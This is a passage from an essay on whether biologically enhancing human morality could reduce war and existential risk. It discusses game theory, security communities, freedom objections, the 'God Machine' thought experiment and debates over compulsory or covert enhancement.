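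Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. If devastating civilisation could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 attackers, with the probability spread evenly over the four tenfold steps, 800 attackers would be enough in about 73 per cent of cases. Halving their number to 400 would lower that to about 65 per cent, and cutting it by 99 per cent to 8 would lower it to about 23 per cent. The larger cut would be valuable unless a single person could use the weapon to kill everyone.

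Perhaps fewer than one person in ten million would want human extinction. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres points out that anyone who set out to cause it would have to want their own death as well as everyone else's. That rules out nearly all governments and political terrorists, who want to rule or change the world and so need people to survive. Torres knows of no major group that has wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. Lone individuals with a grudge are more worrying, because there are potentially far more of them. Many more people might be willing to cause a disaster that killed millions but left survivors.

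This arithmetic applies to weapons that a few people could make without their government noticing, such as an engineered disease once the methods and materials were common. A change of attitude in a handful of governments would still help greatly with nuclear weapons, missile defences and leading AI projects, where the arithmetic does not apply because they need large plants or data centres and the resources of a state or a very large company.

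At first, only specialists might be able to use a new biological technique. Bostrom suggests that screening staff at the relevant laboratories could then give society several years to prepare other defences. The United States already requires such checks for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, but someone who failed them could look for work in a country with weaker rules. Screening also misses people. The FBI concluded that a scientist with a security clearance at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

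Kinder motives would do less to prevent harm that comes from ordinary self-interest. Bostrom imagines an action that slightly raises a person's income but ruins civilisation if half the world's people take it. He thinks a gain of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of them. If people became more altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a gain of 2 per cent instead of 1, this would prevent disaster only when the gain lay between those two figures.

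Kinder motives would not prevent mistakes either. Torres calculates that if 500 people each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of accidentally setting off a doomsday device, the chance that at least one would do so within a decade is about 99 per cent. Harris makes a similar point in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, citing the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Torres suggests in the first essay that raising intelligence might reduce accidents, but doubts in *Agential Risks* that cleverer beings make fewer serious errors. A peaceable world would avoid at least some military accidents, because states without enemies would have no reason to keep missiles ready to launch. But laboratory accidents could still happen. *Agential Risks* describes how an American government laboratory accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu.

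### What a hawk can take from doves

A small number of aggressive people can also do well because everyone else is gentle. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed a way to study this in the 1970s while trying to explain why animals so often settle contests without serious injury. In the hawk-dove game, two players compete for a prize worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured and loses *C*. A dove threatens but retreats if the other player attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, and two doves either share the prize or have an equal chance of winning it.

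| | Average gain against a hawk | Average gain against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| Dove | 0 | *V*/2 |

Suppose the prize, *V*, is worth 10 points and an injury, *C*, takes away 40 points. Doves living among doves gain 5 from each contest, while a lone hawk among them gains 10 because nobody resists it. If others copy whatever succeeds, hawks will multiply until they meet one another so often that they do no better than doves. This happens when hawks make up *V*/*C* of the population, which is a quarter in this case. Deadlier weapons raise *C* and so reduce the share of hawks, but never to zero.

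Doves are safe only if a hawk that attacks one faces a penalty greater than *V*/2, or 5 in the example. If half of all attackers escape punishment, the penalty for the rest has to be more than 10. The penalty could be punishment by a government or the attacker's own guilt. But it has to grow with the prize, so guilt that stops someone from seizing a neighbour's field may not stop a ruler who could seize a continent.

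Retaliation can also supply the penalty. Suppose that everyone behaves like a dove towards peaceful players but fights back against hawks. A hawk then loses 15 on average from each contest, while everyone else gains 5. This kind of peace needs no government, but it depends on people being willing to fight back, so a reform that removed that willingness would destroy it.

The willingness to retaliate could also fade by itself. While there are no hawks, people who would retaliate do no better than pure doves, who would not, so nothing in the game stops the doves from becoming more common. Once doves make up more than 80 per cent of the population, a hawk can gain an advantage again. Sapolsky and Share had a similar worry about the tolerant baboon troop they studied.

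### The price of a gentle reputation

States can exploit a gentle rival without attacking it, through bargaining. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Both would rather settle than fight if the first state gets between 40 and 60, and we can assume they settle at the midpoint, 50. If the first state's people become more averse to violence, so that war would cost it 40, the range runs from 10 to 60 and the midpoint falls to 35. The other state gains 15 without fighting, only because its rival minds war more.

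If both states changed equally, the midpoint would return to 50. A state therefore has a reason to wait for its rival to change first, or to pretend that it has not changed.

War does become less likely in one way, because the range is now 50 points wide instead of 20, which leaves more room for mistakes. The gentler state also does better by accepting 35 than by fighting, which would be worth only 10 to it. People who care most about avoiding bloodshed might find this concession acceptable. But a state that kept making such concessions could give up things that help it defend itself, as Finland feared when Stalin demanded its islands.

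An exaggerated reputation for gentleness can also cause a war. If war would cost the first state only 20, it will fight rather than accept less than 30. A rival that believes the cost is 40 may offer 25, expecting the state to give in. Argentina's military rulers made roughly this mistake when they seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Britain had recently announced that it would withdraw its naval patrol ship from the area, and the rulers did not expect it to fight for a distant territory with about 1,800 inhabitants. The war killed about 900 people.

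### Violence as a duty

The American anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* that people usually hurt others because they feel that it is right, or even that they must, rather than because they want too much for themselves. They may do it to defend a relative, for instance, or to punish a traitor. In a review of the book, Knight (2015) says that Fiske and Rai blame most violence on too much morality rather than too little.

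In an earlier paper, *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* (2011), Rai and Fiske distinguished four moral motives. Each helps people live together, but each can also give them a reason to go to war:

- Unity is the motive to care for one's own group and protect it from threats. It can make killing outsiders feel like self-defence.
- Hierarchy is respect for rank, which can lead soldiers to obey an order to attack civilians.
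- Equality calls for even exchange, including a death for a death.
- Proportionality means that people should get what they deserve, so it can justify a war to punish a guilty nation.

This would change how reformers try to prevent violence. Quartz's *Most violence in the world is motivated by personal morality*, an interview about the theory, gives the example of mental health checks for gun buyers. On this view, such checks would do little to reduce gun violence, because most people who commit it have no mental illness and believe they are in the right.

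The claim about "most" violence is hard to test, because a leader who invades a neighbour for its oil will also talk about justice, and may come to believe it. *The prevailing wisdom*, a chapter of the book (Fiske and Rai, 2014), accepts that people typically have many motives at once, some of which push them away from violence. But the theory matters here even if it does not explain most violence. A sense of duty to one's own group is a better explanation for why people willingly follow leaders into war than the lust for destruction that Einstein blamed. It also fits the Iran survey, in which many Americans valued their own soldiers' lives far above those of foreign civilians.

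Persson and Savulescu hope to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, but both could make a war worse if people were altruistic only towards their compatriots. People would sacrifice more for their own side and feel angrier about what the enemy had done to it. The enhancement would have to extend people's concern beyond their own group, which oxytocin has not reliably done.

In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017), Torres argues that moral enhancement could make some malicious people more dangerous and others less so. The earlier essays suggest that more empathy might well stop a school shooter, who wants his victims to suffer, but might spur on someone who thinks that the highest moral aim is to minimise suffering and that painlessly ending humanity would achieve this. A stronger conscience could also make some radical environmentalists more determined to save other species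 from humans. It could do the same for members of some apocalyptic sects, who believe that the world must end before God can save it. One such sect, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed at least 12 people.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects more broadly that good moral judgement depends on a balance between several capacities, and that strengthening only some of them would lead to mistakes. *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?* replies that strength in one capacity does not necessarily make judgement worse. A more compassionate person can indeed still be fair, but this shows only that the harm is avoidable. A treatment given to billions of people would need much better evidence that the harm had been avoided.

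Removing moral anger altogether would also be dangerous, because the people who feel a duty to defend others are the ones who would resist an aggressor. The safest disposition would be to be reluctant to start violence but ready to stop it. But two hostile countries with that disposition could still fight if each believed that the other had started it.

### Countries that stopped expecting war

The best evidence that attitudes can keep the peace comes from countries that no longer expect to fight one another. In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called such groups security communities. According to Wikipedia's *Security community*, their members believe that they must, and can, solve common problems by "peaceful change", without large-scale force. Some security communities share a government, as the American states do. Others keep separate governments, and Deutsch's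 team found these easier to create and preserve.

The Nordic countries are the standard example of the second kind. Wiberg, in *Nordic peace*, counts 60 wars, including civil wars and wars with outsiders, in the five centuries that ended with the Napoleonic wars, or about one every eight years. In the twentieth century, the only civil war in a Nordic country followed Finland's revolution in 1918, and no Nordic country fought another.

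The Nordic countries still had serious disputes. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, both sides mobilised troops before agreeing to dismantle forts along the border. In 1921 the League of Nations left the Åland Islands under Finnish rule, although nearly all the islanders wanted to join Sweden, and Sweden accepted the decision. In 1933 Norway gave up its claim to eastern Greenland after an international court ruled in Denmark's favour. Einstein was right that a court without force cannot restrain a state determined to fight, but Sweden and Norway were willing to accept rulings against them that neither the League nor the court could have enforced.

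This peace arose without formal institutions above the states to impose it, as Mouritzen (1999) notes in *Enlarging a Security Community*. It did not depend on the Cold War either. Norway and Denmark belonged to NATO, Sweden was neutral and Finland had a treaty with the Soviet Union, and this balance helped keep tension in the region low. The balance disappeared after 1989, but the Nordic countries remained at peace with one another.

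Friendly attitudes probably did not start the peace in Scandinavia. By 1815 Sweden had lost Finland to Russia, Denmark had lost Norway, and neither could hope to dominate the region. Democracy and wealth came later, and so did much of the solidarity. In 1864 Sweden and Norway left Denmark to fight Prussia and Austria alone, despite a popular movement for Scandinavian unity. Weakness and stronger neighbours may have stopped the wars, and decades without war then allowed trust to grow until nobody considered going to war with the others.

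Adler and Barnett (2012), in *Governing Anarchy*, argue that states can find security by building a community of this kind instead of balancing one another's power. The Nordic case supports them and is an exception to the view that lasting peace between states requires a government above them. But a security community protects its members only from one another. The Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939, and Germany invaded Denmark and Norway the following year. Denmark, which had few troops, surrendered within hours.

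### Whether rivals could do the same

Peace is easier to keep between small, similar countries than between great powers, but Britain and the United States also kept it. In 1895 the American government threatened Britain over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Britain agreed to arbitration, and over the following decade it withdrew most of its warships from the Americas, even as the United States overtook it economically. In the earlier example of shifting power, the declining state attacks while it can still win. Britain did not, partly because it was more worried about Germany and partly because it expected to be able to live with American power. The two countries also shared a language and had elected governments. Even so, their armed forces were slow to stop preparing for war with each other. As late as the 1930s, the American army had a plan to fight the British Empire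 by invading Canada.

The United States and China have fewer of these advantages. An essay from E-International Relations lists the three conditions that Deutsch considered essential for a security community with separate governments. Its members must have compatible main political values, be able to respond to one another quickly without violence, and find one another's behaviour predictable. The essay concludes that countries with radically different political systems are unlikely to form such a community, and gives Cuba and the United States during the Cold War as an example.

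But compatible values need not be identical. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, founded in 1967, includes democracies, an absolute monarchy and communist states. War between its members has been rare, although Thailand and Cambodia fought over their border in 2025, killing dozens of people.

Rivals can make progress on the other two conditions without sharing values. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments to communicate faster in an emergency. Rivals could also announce military exercises and let each other observe them. These measures would fall well short of a security community, but they would give trust some time to develop, which took decades in the Nordic and Anglo-American cases.

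Trust can also disappear much faster than it grows. Until 2014, many Russians and Ukrainians could not imagine a war between their countries. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. A year later he said he would not use force, but the Danes had already had to consider an attack that few of them would have imagined before. One leader had made the United States a less predictable ally, although ordinary Americans had not become any more hostile to Denmark.

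## Would changing human dispositions be worth the price?

Even if a treatment did make war less likely, people might have good reasons to refuse it. John Harris objects mainly that it would take away their freedom. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* he borrows from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made people "free to fall". Harris thinks virtue needs this freedom. He locates it in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, so a treatment that closed the gap would produce good behaviour without virtue.

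Persson and Savulescu reply that people with better motives are no less free, whichever account of free will is true. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that improves their motives only changes some of those causes. If free choices are not fully determined, no treatment can fully determine them, and treated people will still sometimes do wrong. Either way, treated people would resemble people who are naturally kind. Most people could not bring themselves to torture a child, and few would call that a loss of freedom.

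This argument is convincing when people choose a treatment to live up to standards they already hold, but less so when someone else decides for them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), objects that freedom also depends on who has power over whom. An argument about causes does not settle whether a treated person's choices are their own or reflect another person's will.

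### Feeling and judgement

Harris also doubts that moral feelings need strengthening. He thinks being good means working out what is best and choosing it for that reason, and he calls extra sympathy "ethically otiose", meaning it serves no moral purpose. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answer that more sympathy could help people act on what they already know to be right. They argue that it would not replace thought, because sympathy is a response to something, such as another person's pain. A drug that dulled awareness of the pain therefore could not strengthen sympathy.

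That is a reasonable account of what a good treatment would do, but real drugs may be less selective. Sparrow points out that ecstasy makes people more compassionate, yet can lead them to act worse when morality requires them to follow a principle or help someone far away. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), Nicholas Agar accepts that a treatment reproducing the whole moral outlook of a great environmental campaigner might do good. But he thinks real treatments would almost inevitably worsen judgement by upsetting the balance between moral capacities. That is a strong claim about treatments that do not exist, though the oxytocin experiments, in which men became more generous only to their own group, show how it could happen.

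Some treatments would interfere with judgement less than others. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* contrasts reducing an emotional bias, or a temptation to act against one's principles, with implanting a powerful desire to give to charity, which might override what a person really wants. Removing biases could also help to prevent war, since leaders who overrate their armies reject settlements they should accept. But it would not stop a leader who had correctly judged that war would be worthwhile.

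### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) presents the best-known thought experiment in this debate, a computer that monitors every human mind and can change any of them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion, but if someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. Savulescu and Persson limit it to grave wrongs because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

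They support the idea with an example adapted from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a device in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You weigh the reasons and decide rightly on your own, so the device never acts. You seem to deserve as much credit as anyone else, even though you could not have decided otherwise. By the same reasoning, people who never come close to committing murder would act just as freely under the God Machine as they do now.

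Harris compares them to someone who stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Because of the lock, this person is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that the person still stays freely, because the locked door played no part in the decision. Both claims can be true, since staying willingly is different from being able to leave. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris argues that the ability to leave matters even if nobody uses it. In his example, officials secretly cancel the passport of someone who never tries to travel and never finds out, but who has still lost the freedom to travel.

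Losing the ability to murder is much less serious than losing the ability to travel. Harris objects that people under the machine could not learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that they could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that nothing a murderer learns is worth a victim's life. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their view that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom.

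Sparrow's objection is harder to answer because it concerns what else the machine could do. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a machine able to remove a plan for murder could also remove a plan to vote against the government, so everyone would depend on it not doing so.

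In their 2016 article, Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine and decide borderline cases. Some rules would be permanent, including the ban on killing innocent people who have not consented. If members of the assembly were about to lift that ban, the machine would change their minds too. This would prevent a majority from legalising murder, but it would also make the designers' definition of "innocent" permanent.

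That definition would matter a great deal in war. A pilot who bombs an arms factory may know that the blast will kill families living nearby. If the machine blocked every such attack, it might end war between people, but an invaded country could no longer use its air force against most military targets in cities. If it allowed attacks in a just war, its designers would have to decide in advance which wars were just, even though each side usually believes its own cause is just.

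Mistakes would also be hard to discover. If each day the machine wrongly interfered with one person in a million, it would alter the minds of 8,000 innocent people, and none of them would know they had anything to complain about.

Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will ever build a God Machine. They do not count it as moral enhancement, because it blocks bad choices without improving anyone's motives. They use it to ask whether people's horror at the idea has a rational basis. The thought experiment supports their claim that the freedom to commit atrocities is worth little compared with the victims' lives. It gives much less support to any real treatment, because a drug would act all day on everyone who took it, including the many who would never have hurt anyone, and might affect decisions that have nothing to do with violence.

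### Volunteers or everyone

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone developed it. They compared it to education and to fluoride in drinking water, and argued that the people who most needed it would be the least willing to take it. According to Harris, they first aimed to guarantee that nobody causes a catastrophe, but have since retreated to merely giving people better motives. Vojin Rakić and Milan Ćirković point out in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016) that Persson and Savulescu neither advocate nor reject compulsion in their later writings.

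Rakić and Ćirković want enhancement to be voluntary. They expect the danger from engineered diseases and similar threats to push societies towards mass surveillance and perhaps totalitarian rule. They accept that humanity has strong reasons to prevent its own extinction, but reject what Rakić calls the "survival at any cost" bias. In their view, freedom is part of what makes people human, so a state that imposed enhancement would already be doing some of the harm it was trying to prevent. They think volunteers would become better at thinking about the distant future and more respectful of other people's liberty, and so might prevent a catastrophe without an authoritarian government.

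Voluntary treatment respects freedom, but it would probably miss most would-be attackers. In the earlier example, 800 of them posed a yearly risk of about 55 per cent even with good policing. If half of humanity volunteered for treatment but only 5 per cent of those 800 did, 760 would remain and the risk would still be about 53 per cent. A government could pay volunteers, but money is unlikely to persuade someone who is prepared to die.

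Rakić and Ćirković's proposal also has an illiberal side. They hope that enhancement will create "post-persons", who reliably act on their moral beliefs and therefore have a higher moral status than people today. Agar has warned that such beings might feel entitled to sacrifice ordinary people, much as people now use monkeys in medical research. Rakić and Ćirković reply that post-persons would have better morals and would feel a duty towards the people who made their existence possible. That may be true, but the idea could be dangerous even if post-persons never existed, because a government that claimed its own citizens were morally superior would have a new excuse for attacking its neighbours.

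In *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019), the American ethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, governments should give it to people without their knowledge. He reasons that a compulsory programme would be a matter of public health, so public health ethics should govern it, and that a secret programme would meet those standards better than an open one. An open programme would have to pursue and punish people who refused, while a secret one would not need to force anyone, could give everyone the same treatment, and would let people go on with their own plans.

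This argument is conditional, so someone who rejects compulsion can accept it without supporting secret treatment. Crutchfield's *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) goes further and argues that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert. A hostile column in The Spectator Australia reports that Crutchfield suggested oxytocin or psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and takes him to mean that governments should put it in the water supply. Oxytocin would work poorly this way because the digestive system breaks down most of it.

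The philosopher Alexander Zambrano raised two objections to the 2019 article, and Crutchfield (2019) disputes them in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*. Zambrano argues that covert enhancement fails the tests that any public health measure must pass before it may restrict liberty, and that it damages people's autonomy more than open compulsion does. His point about autonomy is persuasive. People can protest against a compulsory drug, report its side effects and vote for a party that would end the programme only if they know they are being given it. If they do not know, they may also mistake its effects for their own change of heart.

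A secret programme to make a country's people gentler would also be a poor way to prevent war. Neighbouring countries would relax only if they knew about the change, and they could not know about it if the country's own citizens did not. If they found drugs in its water, they might suspect a plan to treat their populations next.

A voluntary programme would miss the most dangerous people, while a compulsory one would need an authority able to change everyone's dispositions. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) argues that a worldwide institution would have to run the programme. A compulsory programme would therefore need something close to a world government, even though changing dispositions can look like a way of avoiding one. It would also make permanent tyranny easier, because a bad government could remove people's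 wish to overthrow it.

### Who would decide what counts as better?

Someone would have to choose which dispositions to strengthen and by how much. Almost everyone approves of altruism and fairness, but the two can conflict. The antidepressant citalopram seemed to make people avoid harming others but also put up with unfairness. A reformer might regret the second effect, whereas a dictator could find both useful.

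Sparrow argues that any state that ran such a programme would impose one contested view of morality on people who disagreed. If citizens chose that view by democratic vote, it would be the majority's. But the reason for the programme is that ordinary people's morals are not good enough, so he thinks a minority might well claim the right to choose for them. If scientists then said they could measure who was more moral, someone would propose giving those people more votes. Sparrow grants that people who really were morally superior might deserve more power, but he is more afraid of rulers who would use false science to claim superiority.

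Similarly, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included an obsession with reforming society, and confined them to hospitals. The diagnosis was hard to disprove because the government controlled the people qualified to make it.

Obedience would probably be easier to produce than virtue, because a good person has to recognise when an order is wrong. Sparrow therefore wants strong democratic institutions, international controls on the technology and educated citizens who respect one another's rights before any government gets the power to change people's dispositions. He argues that a society with all of these would probably not need moral enhancement.

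He is right that many societies, such as the Nordic countries, have controlled war and terrorism for long periods without changing anyone's biology. But he goes too far in blaming these problems mainly on economic and political inequality within and between nations, and in expecting social justice to do more good than drugs. A just and democratic country could still contain someone who wanted to release an engineered disease. Even a rich democracy can take a long time to identify such a person, as the aftermath of the 2001 anthrax letters showed. Good institutions would reduce the need for enhancement without removing it. They would also make a limited programme, such as voluntary treatment for violent offenders, much less dangerous.

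### Who would resist an invader?

In a 1985 book, Harris noted a common worry that people might not be able to eliminate aggression without also losing better emotions. He asked what love would be like without some aggression towards anyone who would destroy the people one loves. Persson and Savulescu partly agree, accepting that moral behaviour may require some aggression and that anger may be needed to make offenders change their ways. They want the anger to be proportionate to the offence and directed only at people who deserve it.

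They suggest making men more like women in their capacity for sympathy. They argue that this would not make men less free, since women are no less free than men. Men commit about nine in ten murders worldwide, but a lower murder rate may not mean fewer wars. The economists Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish found in *Queens* (2020) that European states were at war more often under queens than under kings between 1480 and 1913. One reason seems to be that other rulers were more likely to attack unmarried queens, perhaps expecting them to be weak.

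People averse to all violence would still have some power to resist. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. This may be partly because people take up arms when peaceful protest looks hopeless. Peaceful resistance also has limits against an invader. After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, civilians argued with the soldiers and took down road signs to confuse them, but within eight months Moscow had replaced the country's reformist leader.

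Nonviolent campaigns often succeed because soldiers or police refuse to fire on the crowd. If everyone hated violence, a tyrant would struggle to find anyone willing to shoot. But one regiment exempt from the change might be able to rule a population that could not fight back, and an army of machines would not need human soldiers. Making people completely averse to violence is therefore a great risk unless the change also covers the people who control the weapons.

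Trying to reduce only cruelty would avoid some of this danger. People who had become less cruel could still defend their country, and would be less likely to torture prisoners or massacre civilians. But it would leave most causes of war in place. For example, a government that doesn't enjoy anyone's suffering may still attack a rival because it fears the rival will be stronger in ten years.

Concern for strangers would do more to prevent war, but it would still put the more caring side at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, both prefer peace when the first gets between 40 and 60 of a prize worth 100. If only the first state counts half of the other's gains as its own, the range widens to between 20 and 60. A settlement is then easier to find, but the midpoint falls from 50 to 40. If both states do so, the range is 20 to 80 and the midpoint returns to 50.

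Concern for foreigners could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which relies on a threat to kill millions of them. If only one side became unwilling to carry out that threat, its rival might take more risks. Caring about strangers might also lead people to support a war to save those whom a foreign government was massacring, though such a war may sometimes be right.

### What education shares with drugs

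Several of these objections also apply to teaching and changed norms. Schools have to choose which values to teach, and governments can teach obedience, as Nazi Germany did through the Hitler Youth, which had more than 7 million members by 1939. Teaching children to be peaceful can also weaken a country's defences if its rivals teach theirs to fight.

Other objections apply mainly to biological means. Sparrow, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argues that teachers treat their pupils as people who can ask for reasons and reject bad ones, whereas someone who gives a drug only needs it to work. In his view, this difference affects freedom even if a lesson and a drug change the brain in exactly the same way. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* (2021) goes further, claiming that biological treatment makes people passive recipients even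 when they consent, while education usually requires them to take part.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Small children cannot argue with their parents, and propaganda is designed to discourage argument. An adult who takes a drug after careful thought, and can stop at any time, may be more in control than a child in a strict religious school. Consent and the ability to stop matter more than whether the method is biological. Genetic selection does badly on both counts, since children can neither consent to it nor undo it.

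Education is also much harder to keep secret, because pupils know they are being taught and can compare the lesson with what they see. In February 1933 students at the Oxford Union, a debating society, voted 275 to 153 that they would "in no circumstances fight" for king and country. When Britain went to war with Hitler in 1939, students of that generation joined the forces in large numbers. Because they were free to change their minds when the facts changed, their pacifism was less dangerous to their country but also a less reliable source of peace.
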